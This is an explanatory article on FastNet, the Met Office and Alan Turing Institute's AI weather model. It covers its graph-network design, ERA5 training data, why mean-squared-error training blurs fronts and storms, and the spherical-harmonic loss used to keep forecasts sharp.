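# Physically consistent AI weather forecasts from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute

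## What did the Met Office and the Turing Institute announce?

FastNet is an AI model that forecasts the weather for the whole globe up to ten days ahead. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, have been developing it together since 2023. Conventional forecasting models calculate the weather from the equations of atmospheric physics. FastNet instead learned from about forty years of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it builds a forecast by applying what it learned repeatedly. Several organisations now have models of this kind, and the better ones match or beat conventional models on average error while using a small fraction of the computing power. A known weakness of these models is that their forecasts look smoother than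 real weather, with softened fronts and storms that are too mild.

In July 2026 the two organisations announced research on that weakness. The Met Office's press release, *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, came out on or before 10 July, when the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International reported the news. In it, the Met Office described a new way of training FastNet that keeps fine detail, such as cold fronts, sharp. It said FastNet was about as accurate as its Global Model, the physics-based system behind its operational worldwide forecasts, and more accurate on some measures. It also said that in tests on two destructive storms, Hurricane Ian (2022) and Storm Ciarán (2023), the retrained model gave more realistic storm cores, higher and more accurate peak winds, and a better match between pressure and wind. The Met Office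 added that FastNet is not yet operational.

*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, volume 5, issue 3. A preprint (2025) had been public since September 2025. The two abstracts differ only slightly in wording, so the main claims did not change in peer review. Those claims are more modest than those in the press release. In the preprint, Dunstan and colleagues called their results a proof of principle and said that they had not searched for the best settings for their method.

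### How the project began

The Met Office and the Turing Institute agreed to do research together in 2020, when they signed what the Met Office called an "operational alliance" (*Boosting research at junction of climate science and AI*). The forecasting project came later, under some pressure. By 2023, AI models from technology companies, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were rivalling the best physics-based forecasts. "We realised the race had started and we had ground to make up," Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, told AI Magazine (2026). Axios reported the same contest among national weather agencies, which had until then competed to have the most advanced conventional model (*The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting*, 2023).

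The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute announced their project on 31 October 2023. According to the Met Office's *AI to take weather forecasting by storm* (2023), researchers would first build a graph neural network, a type of AI model that passes information between linked points, and test it against existing methods. They would then install it on the Met Office's supercomputing system, where they could routinely compare its forecasts with those from existing methods. The stated aim was to improve warnings of extreme weather, such as exceptional rainfall and severe thunderstorms.

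The Met Office's 2024 progress report, *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts*, introduced FastNet by name (Fastnet is one of the sea areas in the BBC's Shipping Forecast) and already described its performance as comparable to the Global Model's on some metrics. In the 2026 announcement, the Met Office presented comparable accuracy as something FastNet "now achieves" with the new training. In the preprint, however, Dunstan and colleagues found that FastNet trained in the ordinary way already had lower average errors than the Global Model for most of the quantities they plotted, and that the main change to the training increased those errors by a few per cent. The new training therefore sharpened the forecasts with little loss of accuracy, rather than bringing FastNet level with the Global Model.

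The preprint came out in September 2025, along with a companion report on the model's design, *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025). The journal paper and the press release followed in 2026. In November 2026 the Met Office still described FastNet as experimental in *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*. It was publishing a sample forecast every day and warning people not to base decisions on it.

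### Two ways to forecast the weather

Meteorologists call the conventional method numerical weather prediction (NWP). It begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft leave gaps, so forecasters combine them with a recent short-range forecast, which fills the gaps with physically plausible values. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, explains this step, called data assimilation, in *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Data assimilation produces an analysis, a complete map of the atmosphere at one moment on a three-dimensional grid.

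A supercomputer then uses the analysis to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture at every point of the grid, which gives the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the time the forecaster wants. Finer grids need much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many points across the map and also requires shorter time steps. The Met Office runs a model with points 1.5 kilometres apart over the UK, but noted in 2024 that a grid that fine would need too much computing power over an area the size of Europe.

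An AI weather model starts from the same kind of analysis but does not solve equations of motion. Its developers trained it on many thousands of pairs of past weather maps, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it could predict the second map from the first. FastNet's paired maps are six hours apart, so to forecast three days ahead it makes twelve predictions in a row, each starting from the result of the one before.

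Nearly all the computing goes into training the model, which happens once. After that, each forecast takes little computing. Daub and colleagues trained the coarser of two versions of FastNet on eight graphics processors, the chips that most AI work uses. The first phase took two and a quarter days and the second just over three. The Met Office has said that AI models can "in some cases" be up to tens of thousands of times as fast as traditional methods. Such speed would allow more frequent forecasts, or many more of them at once.

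The physics-based models are still necessary because AI models get both their training data and their starting analysis from systems built around numerical weather prediction (NWP). They are also needed because AI models learn from examples and may do badly on weather with few precedents. The Met Office itself has written that AI models do not yet fully capture the underlying physics and may struggle with rare or extreme events. That is why the announcement gives the storm tests such prominence.

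### ERA5, the record FastNet learned from

FastNet trains on past weather from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, or reconstruction, of the global atmosphere. ECMWF makes it by running data assimilation over old observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model. Everyday analyses come from models that forecasters keep upgrading, so a series of them contains jumps caused by the upgrades. A reanalysis largely avoids these jumps and can also use observations that reached ECMWF too late for the forecast of the day.

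ERA5 is therefore the best available estimate of what happened, on a regular grid with no gaps. It is still partly the output of a physics-based model, and any errors in that model can pass into FastNet. Dunstan and colleagues trained FastNet on data from 1980 to 2020, used 2021 to check progress, and kept 2022 for the test, so that FastNet was scored on weather that was not used in training.

In the press release, the Met Office captioned a map from ERA5 as "existing forecasting capability", but the map shows the best available reconstruction of the weather that occurred, not a forecast. The two FastNet maps beside it are attempts to predict that weather. FastNet also started its test forecasts from ERA5, which can include information that a forecaster working live would not yet have had. Daub and colleagues wrote that FastNet still needed testing from operational analyses before anyone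 could rely on it. FastNet matched the Global Model's 2022 forecasts, but the Met Office upgraded the model in February 2026. Simon Vosper, the Met Office's director of science, called the upgrade the biggest step forward in its forecasting systems for many years.

### How to score a forecast

Daub and colleagues compared FastNet with the Global Model at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. Lead time is the time between a forecast's starting point and the moment it predicts. For example, a forecast for midnight on Thursday that starts from Monday's midnight analysis has a lead time of 72 hours. Errors grow with lead time, so a claim about accuracy means little without a stated lead time.

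A deterministic forecast is a single prediction, with one map for each time. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, or use varied versions of the model, to represent the range of possible outcomes. If 45 of 50 forecasts in an ensemble have rain in Exeter, a forecaster can give a 90% chance of rain. If the ensemble is good, rain will fall nine times in ten in such cases. The FastNet research deals with deterministic forecasts. Dunstan and colleagues acknowledged that ensembles are growing in importance, but argued that a good ensemble depends on good individual forecasts.

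The usual measure of accuracy is root mean squared error, or RMSE. Suppose that a forecast gives 11 °C for Exeter, 14 °C for London and 13 °C for Aberdeen, and that the thermometers then read 12, 13 and 8. The errors are −1, +1 and +5 degrees. Squaring them gives 1, 1 and 25, which removes the minus sign. The mean of the three squares is 27 ÷ 3 = 9; this is the mean squared error, or MSE. Its square root brings the result back to degrees:

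RMSE = √((1 + 1 + 25) ÷ 3) = √9 = 3 °C

The average size of the three misses, ignoring their signs, is about 2.3 °C. RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight. Aberdeen's miss alone contributes 25 of the 27 units in the sum of squares. For a global forecast, the sum includes every grid point and every forecast in the year. Each point is also weighted by the area it represents, because points on a latitude–longitude grid are closer together near the poles.

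Developers of AI weather models also commonly use MSE in training as the loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. At each step, the computer makes a forecast from a past map, calculates the loss by comparing the forecast with what followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss. The model therefore learns to avoid only what the loss function penalises. FastNet's developers began with MSE too, and the research they announced in 2026 consists of three changes to this loss function.

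### What the forecasts predict

FastNet predicts dozens of quantities at every grid point. Four of them carry most of the argument about its quality.

Mean sea-level pressure is the air pressure at the surface, corrected for altitude so that mountains do not show up as permanent areas of low pressure. The contour lines on a television weather map show this pressure, and its value at a storm's centre is a standard measure of the storm's strength.

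Geopotential at 500 hectopascals (hPa) describes the air much higher up, at roughly five and a half kilometres. Pressure falls from about 1,013 hPa at sea level to 500 hPa at that height, with half the atmosphere's mass below. Geopotential is the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air there from sea level, and dividing it by the strength of gravity gives a height. Maps of this height show the large atmospheric waves that steer weather systems. Forecasters have long used it to test whether a model has the large-scale pattern right, and it is the only variable in the FastNet comparisons on which the Global Model did better in the first few days.

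The other two are wind and temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 kilometres up. The ground affects the air much less at that height, so fronts stand out as sharp temperature contrasts and a storm's winds show up clearly.

These quantities depend on one another. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation makes the wind blow roughly along the contours of geopotential, and it blows faster where the contours are closer together. A forecast that lowers a storm's central pressure while weakening the winds around it will usually be physically wrong, even if each error is small. Dunstan and colleagues use "physical consistency" to mean realistic structure at large and small scales and realistic relations between variables. They do not mean that FastNet enforces laws such as the conservation of mass or energy.

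Dunstan and colleagues set out to correct three faults that they describe as common in deterministic AI models:

- Blurring is the loss of small-scale detail and contrast, and it worsens as the lead time grows.
- False patterns are marks that the structure of the AI model leaves in its forecasts, such as a honeycomb texture in the winds calculated from FastNet's geopotential.
- Slow winds are a tendency to predict wind speeds that are too low, above all in the strongest storms.

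## How does FastNet make a forecast?

Each six-hour step of a FastNet forecast has three stages. An encoder moves the weather data from a map grid onto a coarser mesh of points spread evenly around the globe. A processor updates the numbers on the mesh, and a decoder converts the result into a change in the weather at each point of the original grid. Adding that change to the weather at the start of the step gives the forecast. The developers took most of this design from two earlier models and looked for improvements in how the model is trained.

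### What goes in and what comes out

FastNet starts from a single snapshot of the atmosphere. At every grid point, the snapshot includes five variables on each of 13 pressure levels, from 1,000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa, about 20 kilometres high. These variables are geopotential, temperature, specific humidity (the share of the air's mass that is water vapour) and the two horizontal components of the wind, west–east and south–north. Seven more fields describe conditions at or near the surface: surface pressure, mean sea-level pressure, the temperature of the ground or sea surface, the temperature and dew point at two metres, and the two wind components at ten metres. FastNet predicts all of these, which makes 5 × 13 + 7 = 72 numbers per grid point.

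Another 13 inputs are forcing fields, which FastNet does not predict because they can be calculated in advance. Some never change, such as latitude and longitude, the height and ruggedness of the terrain, and a map of land and sea. The rest change predictably: the time of day, the time of year and the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere.

FastNet's published list of variables does not include precipitation, although the project's stated aims in 2023 included better warnings of exceptional rainfall. Forecasting rain with this version would need another model to estimate it from FastNet's humidity, temperature and wind. Google DeepMind's model predicts precipitation, but *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out of the scoring because ERA5's precipitation data have known biases.

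### One six-hour step

The version of FastNet in the loss experiments has a grid of about 40,000 points, roughly 104 kilometres apart. Unlike a latitude–longitude grid, it has fewer points on the smaller circles of latitude near the poles, which keeps the spacing roughly even and reduces the computation needed.

The mesh begins as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, fitted inside the globe. Splitting each triangle into four and moving the new corners out to the globe's surface makes the mesh finer. Five rounds of this give 10,242 points about 2°, or 220 kilometres, apart, with links between neighbouring points. Mathematicians call a set of linked points a graph. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers at each point and updates it using the lists at the points linked to it.

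To get the weather onto the mesh, the encoder links each grid point to its two nearest mesh points. Each mesh point gets a list of 768 numbers that summarises the weather around it. Training determines what each number represents. Although the mesh is coarser than the grid, it holds more numbers in total, about 7.9 million against 3.4 million, so it does not have to discard detail. The mesh does show up in the forecasts, however, as the honeycomb texture in FastNet's calculated winds.

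The processor then carries out 16 rounds of message passing. In each round, a small neural network computes a message for every link, and a second one uses the messages to update every point. In symbols, for a point v and the points u linked to it:

message from u to v = ψ(x_u, x_v, e_uv)

new x_v = x_v + φ(x_v, sum of all messages arriving at v)

Here x_u and x_v are the lists of numbers at the two points, and e_uv describes the link, for example its length and direction. The small networks ψ and φ multiply their inputs by numbers learned in training, add the results and apply a simple non-linear function. Each round has its own ψ and φ, but uses the same ψ for every link on the globe, so FastNet can also use a relationship it learns from Atlantic weather over the Pacific.

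After one round, the list at a mesh point over Ireland depends on conditions at its immediate neighbours, about 220 kilometres away. Those neighbours have also taken in messages from their own neighbours, so after two rounds the list depends on conditions up to 440 kilometres away. With only these links, 16 rounds would extend the reach to about 3,500 kilometres. FastNet therefore also keeps the links from every earlier stage of the splitting, including the roughly 7,000-kilometre links between the 12 original corners. The longer links let information cross the globe in a few rounds, and they add only a third to the total number of links, by Lam and colleagues' count for a mesh of this size.

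The decoder brings the result back to the grid. For each grid point, another small network converts the lists from the three nearest mesh points into 72 predicted changes. If the temperature at 850 hPa is 4 °C and the predicted change is −1.5 °C, the forecast is 2.5 °C. Daub and colleagues predict changes because earlier research found that, for a six-hour step, this works better than predicting the whole map from scratch.

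### From six hours to ten days

A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps in a row. Before each step after the first, the computer moves the clock and sunlight fields on by six hours. The first step starts from an analysis of the real atmosphere, but each later step starts from FastNet's previous output, so any errors in that output carry forward.

The six-hour interval is a compromise. In tests on an earlier model, Keisler (2022), *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, found that six-hour steps gave better forecasts over several days than three-hour or twelve-hour steps. Keisler attributed this to shorter steps giving errors more chances to build up and longer steps making each prediction harder. A drawback of the six-hour interval is that a storm may peak between two of FastNet's maps.

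FastNet starts from a single snapshot, the current one, because Daub and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried adding past states. GraphCast also uses the snapshot from six hours earlier, because Lam and colleagues found that two worked better than one. According to the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global*, which accompanies the public release of version 1.1, the model makes forecasts on a single A100 graphics processor and can also run without one.

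### What FastNet took from earlier models

Keisler's 2022 model already had FastNet's main features: an encoder, a processor on an icosahedral mesh, a decoder that returns a six-hour change, and training over several steps. It used nine rounds of message passing on a mesh with points about 330 kilometres apart, and had no long-distance links. Training took five and a half days on one A100 GPU and cost about $370. At 1° resolution, its forecasts from ERA5 starting conditions were comparable in accuracy to those of leading physics-based models. Dunstan and colleagues credit this work with first showing the potential of forecasting from data alone.

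GraphCast followed later in 2022. FastNet takes from it the mesh with links of many lengths, the 16 rounds with separate networks, and most of the weights in the training formula below. GraphCast is much larger than FastNet's 1° version. It has 37 pressure levels, predicts 227 variables per grid point, and took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's own AI chips. FastNet has fewer variables but keeps a longer list of numbers at each mesh point, 768 compared with GraphCast's 512.

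Dunstan and colleagues didn't invent a new design because models with very different structures all produce competitive forecasts. This suggested to them that training data, the way developers define the learning task, and computing efficiency also matter, and that structure may not be the main factor. Their research changes the definition of the task. If they are right, other developers could adopt the same changes without rebuilding their models.

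### Two resolutions

Daub and colleagues trained FastNet at two resolutions, with the same basic design:

| | 1° version | 0.25° version |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | about 104 km | about 31 km |
| Grid points | about 40,000 | 542,080 |
| Mesh points | 10,242 | 40,962 |
| Pre-training | 2.25 days on 8 A100 processors | about 5.75 days on 24 processors |
| Fine-tuning | 76 hours, up to 12 steps | 47 hours, up to 7 steps |

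Pre-training took 18 processor-days (days multiplied by processors) at 1° and 138 at 0.25°, nearly eight times as many. This is probably why Dunstan and colleagues ran their loss experiments at 1°, since they had to train several variants of the model and, for one of their three changes, repeat the pre-training from the beginning.

The 1° version had also given Daub and colleagues their best results, but this does not mean a coarse grid is better in general. They scored both versions on a 1.5° grid, which is too coarse to show the extra detail in the finer forecasts, and the 0.25° version was still improving when its fine-tuning ended. The 1° grid also limits what the loss experiments can show about storms, since the eye of a hurricane is usually smaller than the gap between two grid points.

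### Training the baseline

Before changing the loss function, the developers trained a baseline FastNet with a weighted form of mean squared error (MSE). Both FastNet papers give the same formula:

L = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/T) Σ_τ Σ_j s_j w_j (x̂_j − x_j)²

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The bracket is the error in variable j, which is the forecast value x̂_j minus the ERA5 value x_j. The computer squares this error at every grid point. GraphCast's version of the formula also weights each point by the area it represents, but FastNet's grid is even enough not to need this weighting.

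The factor s_j, which is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour changes, puts different quantities on a common scale. Suppose that temperature at some level typically changes by 2 °C in six hours and pressure by 200 pascals. An error of 1 °C then contributes 1² ÷ 2² = 0.25 to the loss, and an error of 100 pascals contributes 100² ÷ 200² = 0.25. Each error is half a typical change, so the two count equally. Keisler scaled the errors by three-hour changes and found that this was one of the most important choices for good performance. It worked much better than scaling by each variable's overall variation.

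The factor w_j sets how much an error in each field counts. On the pressure levels it is proportional to pressure, so an error at 1,000 hPa counts twice as much as one at 500 hPa and 20 times as much as one at 50 hPa. This favours the dense lower air, where people experience the weather. Among the surface fields, temperature at two metres has a weight of 1, and the others, including mean sea-level pressure and the ten-metre winds, each have a weight of 0.1. The developers chose these weights by judgement, and the choice affects the results. Dunstan and colleagues suspect that FastNet forecasts geopotential at 500 hPa relatively poorly because they gave geopotential too little weight.

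Σ_j sums the errors over the 72 predicted variables. The next part averages over the T forecast steps, and the last averages over D, the batch of starting times used for each adjustment to the model. Daub and colleagues used batches of 16 for the 1° version. Every term is an error in one variable at one place and time, so the formula has no separate penalty for a front that is too smooth or a wind that does not fit the pressure pattern.

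Training with this formula has two phases. In the first, pre-training, T is 1, so the loss covers a single six-hour step. The data has four maps a day from 1980 to 2020, so one pass through it, called an epoch, covers about 60,000 examples. Daub and colleagues pre-trained version 1.0 for 100 epochs at 1°. Dunstan and colleagues report in their preprint that they pre-trained the baseline in the loss experiments for 150 epochs.

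A model trained only on single steps has always started from ERA5, but in a real forecast it must start from its own imperfect output in 39 of 40 steps. Fine-tuning prepares it for this by running several steps in a row, feeding each prediction back in, and calculating the loss over the whole sequence. The sequences gradually get longer, and the adjustments to the model are much smaller than in pre-training. For the 1° version of FastNet 1.0, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment was a ten-thousandth of its pre-training peak.

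The two papers also differ on how long the sequences became. Daub and colleagues tried up to 12 steps (three days) but kept the model trained on seven (42 hours). Dunstan and colleagues describe fine-tuning on up to 12. According to the model card for version 1.1, fine-tuning with MSE went to seven steps and a further stage with the new loss function went to 12, which may explain the difference.

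Daub and colleagues chose seven steps by measuring the error in temperature at 850 hPa each time they lengthened the sequence. At first, longer sequences improved the forecasts for several days ahead but made the six-hour forecast slightly worse. Beyond seven steps, the longer-range forecasts stopped improving and the three-day forecast began to get worse. Each extension also made the forecasts blurrier, and by that point the extra smoothing no longer reduced the error.

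## Why do AI weather models blur fronts and storms?

Longer training sequences made FastNet's forecasts blurrier and, up to a point, lowered their errors. These effects occurred together because of how squared error penalizes slightly misplaced features.

### The double penalty

If a storm has strength 10 in one grid cell and 0 in the others, a forecast that puts it one cell too far east makes two errors. It is 10 too low where the storm is and 10 too high in the next cell, so the total squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm makes only the first error and scores 100. Most people would prefer the forecast that warned of a storm but misplaced it by one cell, yet its squared error is twice as large.

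Meteorologists knew about the double penalty, which counts a misplaced storm as two errors, long before AI models, as a nuisance in scoring forecasts. A physics-based model with a finer grid produces more small features and can misplace more of them, so an improved model can get a worse score. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effect does more harm in training. The score shapes what an AI model learns, while scoring a physics-based model doesn't change the storms it calculates.

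### Why the average wins

Now suppose the storm is equally likely to hit cell A or cell B, and the starting data doesn't show which it will hit. The table gives the total squared error of three possible forecasts.

| Forecast for A and B | If the storm hits A | If the storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Forecasting 5 in both cells is certain to be wrong, by 5 in each, and it still costs half as much on average as picking a cell. No other pair of numbers does better. For any uncertain quantity,

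expected squared error = variance of the possible outcomes + (forecast − average outcome)²

The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the forecast equals the average. If the chance of a hit on A rises to 70%, the best forecast becomes 7 and 3. If the storm is equally likely to be in any of ten cells, the best forecast is 1 in each, so the storm almost disappears from the map. The squared error of that forecast is 90, compared with 100 for forecasting no storm and an average of 180 for picking one cell.

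Statisticians call this best forecast the conditional mean, which is the average of everything that could follow from the known starting conditions. If forecasts were scored by the size of their errors, without squaring them, the storm would still be missing from the best forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best forecast is then the median, which is zero everywhere in the ten-cell case.

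ERA5 has only one outcome for each starting map. But many maps in the 41 years of data resemble one another and were followed by different weather, partly because a map with points 104 kilometres apart omits details that affect what happens next. An adjustment that sharpens FastNet's forecast in one of these cases makes it worse in another, so forecasts close to the average of the outcomes give the lowest total loss.

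Averaging blurs a front in the same way. Suppose five grid points lie in a line, with air at 4 °C to the west of a cold front and 12 °C to the east, and the front is equally likely to be in any of the four gaps between them. In every outcome, the temperature jumps by 8 degrees between two neighbouring points. Averaging the outcomes gives 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 °C, a steady rise along the whole line. An MSE-trained model therefore learns to forecast weather that may never occur, such as a front with no edge or two half-strength storms when only one full-strength storm is possible.

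### Measuring blur with a power spectrum

Blurred maps are hard to compare by eye, so researchers split each map into waves of different lengths, much as an audio engineer splits a recording into bass and treble. The wavenumber, k, is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about 40,000 kilometres divided by k. Wavenumber 5 corresponds to waves 8,000 kilometres long, and wavenumber 100 to waves of 400 kilometres.

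On a sphere the waves are two-dimensional patterns called spherical harmonics, and several patterns share each wavenumber. The power at wavenumber k is the sum of their squared amplitudes:

power at k = Σ_l |α(k, l)|²

Here α(k, l) is the amount of pattern l that the map contains. A power spectrum is a graph of power against wavenumber. Power depends on the square of the amplitude, so a forecast that halves the amplitude of every 400-kilometre wave keeps a quarter of the power at wavenumber 100. The spectrum of a blurred forecast follows that of real weather at low wavenumbers and drops below it at high ones.

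Small scales suffer most because a given error in position matters more to a short wave. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give the mean squared error for a wave of amplitude A that a forecast has shifted sideways. For a wavelength λ and a shift d, it is

A² × [1 − cos(360° × d ÷ λ)]

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of A² ÷ 2. If a wave 4,000 kilometres long is 100 kilometres out of place, the error is about 0.012 A², a fortieth of the error from leaving it out. For a 400-kilometre wave, the same shift gives an error of A², twice the error from leaving it out, which is the same 200-to-100 ratio as for the misplaced storm.

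A model can also shrink a wave without removing it. Subich and colleagues worked out by how much, for a quantity with a true variance of 1. If the forecast has standard deviation σ and its correlation with the truth is ρ, then

expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The expected squared error is lowest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (σ = 1) has an expected squared error of 0.8, while one with damped variation (σ = 0.6) has an error of 0.64. Squared error over the globe is the sum of the squared errors at every scale, so the result applies to each wavenumber separately. A model trained on MSE should therefore damp less predictable scales more.

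### Missing detail in trained models

Subich and colleagues found this pattern by tracking the 850 hPa temperature forecasts of a 1° version of GraphCast during training. At wavenumber 100, the amplitude of the forecast waves fell early on, then partly recovered as the model became better at predicting them. After the first rapid adjustment, the ratio of forecast amplitude to true amplitude stayed close to the coherence, which measures how well the forecast pattern lines up with the true one at a given scale.

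Garg and colleagues tested ten AI models for the same effect, running each from 30 starting dates. Seven of the models, which differed widely in structure, were trained with MSE. After one day, the seven models' spectra for 500 hPa geopotential were close to ERA5's. By day five, they had less than half the true power at wavenumber 80 (500 kilometres), and by day 15 the shortfall had spread to wavenumber 30 (about 1,300 kilometres). The three models trained with other loss functions kept their small-scale power, and one of them had too much.

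This suggests that the loss function causes the blurring, although Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the ten models also differed in their data and training schedules. Subich and colleagues provide better evidence. They kept GraphCast's structure, trained it further with a different loss function, and recovered most of the missing detail. FastNet's developers later adapted that loss function.

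A fine grid does not prevent blurring. The GraphCast model that Subich and colleagues started from has grid points about 28 kilometres apart, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their power at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of 1,250 kilometres. They describe the 25% threshold as somewhat arbitrary. Dunstan and colleagues found that baseline FastNet had too little power at wavelengths shorter than about 4,000 kilometres (wavenumber 10), and that the shortfall grew as the forecast lead time increased from 6 to 72 hours.

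### When more smoothing stopped helping

Daub and colleagues measured blur directly in the experiment that led them to fine-tune FastNet on sequences of seven steps. Each time they lengthened the sequence, they calculated the RMSE between the power spectra of the forecasts and ERA5 at wavelengths from 200 to 2,000 kilometres. A larger RMSE meant a blurrier forecast.

At first the results fit the averaging argument. More outcomes are possible at 42 hours than at six, so their average is smoother. Training on longer sequences should therefore produce smoother forecasts with lower errors several days ahead. FastNet uses the same six-hour step throughout a forecast, so it cannot smooth only the later steps, which would explain the slight loss of accuracy at six hours. Within each forecast, most of the blur developed in the first 48 hours and then increased slowly.

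With longer sequences, the mismatch between the spectra grew much faster and accuracy did not improve further. Daub and colleagues are not quite consistent about where this change came. They settled on seven steps, but elsewhere in their report they put the turning point at eight or nine.

The double penalty doesn't explain this second stage. Smoothing beyond the average raises squared error, so training to reduce squared error should not cause it. Daub and colleagues suggest that the training was failing in the longest runs. Another possible reason is that the loss adds up 72 variables over every step, so one variable can get worse at one lead time while the total improves. Seven steps is not a general limit, because Keisler's 1° model kept improving up to twelve, though the gains were small by then.

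### What users lose

Blurring does little harm to forecasts of where a large storm will go. Air currents thousands of kilometres across steer the storm, and AI models predict those well, but the storm's strength depends on a much smaller core. In Subich and colleagues' example, the original GraphCast predicted Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 kilometres five days ahead but made the storm far too weak. Its forecast of Storm Eunice, which hit north-west Europe in February 2022, was also too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead. Baseline FastNet also underestimated Ian's peak winds.

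Besides blur and a coarse grid, errors in the training data can make forecast storms too weak. Beucler and colleagues note that ERA5 represents the intensity of tropical cyclones inaccurately, and a model trained on it can reproduce that error whatever its loss function.

In its press release, the Met Office described a blurred forecast as "a safe, averaged prediction". Averaging protects the model's score, but it can endanger anyone who uses a threshold to decide when to act. If each cell in the two-cell example has a harbour that closes when the forecast reaches strength 8, both harbours stay open under the forecast of 5, although a storm of strength 10 is certain to reach one of them.

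Blurring also makes models harder to compare. A physics-based forecast with sharp storms incurs the full double penalty, while a smooth AI forecast avoids much of it, so part of an AI model's lead in RMSE may come from smoothing. To address this, GraphCast's developers repeated their comparison with blurring tuned to give the best scores, and Subich and colleagues accept that GraphCast's advantage did not come only from its smoothness.

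### The case for a smooth forecast

The smooth forecast is still the right one for someone who wants the lowest expected squared error. An electricity supplier might want this if it uses tomorrow's forecast temperature to estimate demand and its costs rise with the square of the forecast error. In the two-cell example, replacing the average with one sharp possibility would double the supplier's expected loss from 50 to 100.

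Forecasters often smooth their forecasts on purpose by averaging an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests this with Aardvark, an AI model that works directly from observations. The average of an Aardvark ensemble had an RMSE 11% lower than the original single forecast, and the gap widened from 8% on day one to 13.6% on day ten. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an Nvidia model that produces sharp individual forecasts, acknowledges that these forecasts lose skill at long lead times, when blurry predictions have the advantage.

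Smoothing may also help keep long forecasts stable, because damping the small scales can stop errors there from building up with each step. For this reason, Beucler and colleagues call the trade-off "not necessarily a defect", but they recommend other methods for estimating risk or local impacts.

The argument for the average applies only to the quantity being forecast, but many users need to calculate something else from it. For example, below a turbine's maximum output, the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If the wind speed is equally likely to be 4 or 10 metres per second, the average is 7, and 7³ is 343. The average of 4³ and 10³ is 532, so the best forecast of wind speed would understate the expected power by more than a third.

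A single smooth forecast is an even weaker basis for decisions about extremes. In the Aardvark study, researchers also scored forecasts by their value to people deciding whether to act on unusually high or low readings, from 0 for long-term averages to 1 for a perfect forecast. By day ten, the single forecast scored at most 0.07, and the full ensemble 0.32. A single forecast with sharper storms would not necessarily close that gap, because it would still show only one of the possible outcomes.

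## How does the new loss function keep forecasts sharp?

A model trained on MSE weakens the waves it cannot predict well, because weaker waves add less error when they are in the wrong place. The main change to FastNet's training is a loss function that removes this advantage. Subich and colleagues, four researchers at Environment and Climate Change Canada, published the idea at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They wanted a model that could produce one sharp forecast without having to represent the full range of possible outcomes. Dunstan and colleagues adapted that group's loss function for FastNet and called their version the modified spherical harmonic (MSH) loss.

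### Separating strength from alignment

Take one variable and one wavenumber. Let a be the power of the forecast at that wavenumber, b the power of the true map, and C the coherence between them. C is 1 if the two patterns line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The squared error at that wavenumber is

a + b − 2√(ab) × C

Subtracting 2√(ab) and adding it back gives the same quantity in a more useful form:

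(√a − √b)² + 2√(ab) × (1 − C)

The part before the plus sign is an amplitude error, which is zero when the forecast waves are as strong as the real ones. The part after it is an alignment error, which is zero when the waves are in the right places. But the alignment error also depends on the forecast's own power, *a*, so a model can reduce it by weakening its waves without placing them any better.

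Subich and colleagues replaced √(ab) with the larger of the two powers:

MSH loss = (√a − √b)² + 2 × max(a, b) × (1 − C)

If the forecast is too weak, the larger power is b, which the model cannot change. Weakening the waves further then increases the amplitude error and leaves the alignment error unchanged. If the forecast is too strong, both errors grow with a. The loss is therefore lowest when a equals b, whatever the coherence.

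Suppose that the true power is 1 and the coherence is 0.5:

| Forecast power | Forecast amplitude | Squared error | MSH loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | half the true value | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | correct | 1 | 1 |
| 2.25 | one and a half times the true value | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The MSH loss is lowest for the forecast with realistic waves, while squared error is lowest for the one with half-strength waves. The MSH loss is also asymmetric. In this case, it is twice as high for waves that are 50% too strong as for waves that are 50% too weak. Better alignment still reduces the loss, from 1 to 0.8 when the coherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at the correct power.

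The new loss function makes little difference at large scales, where AI models predict well. With a coherence of 0.95, squared error is lowest when the forecast has 90% of the true power. The two losses differ most at small scales and long lead times.

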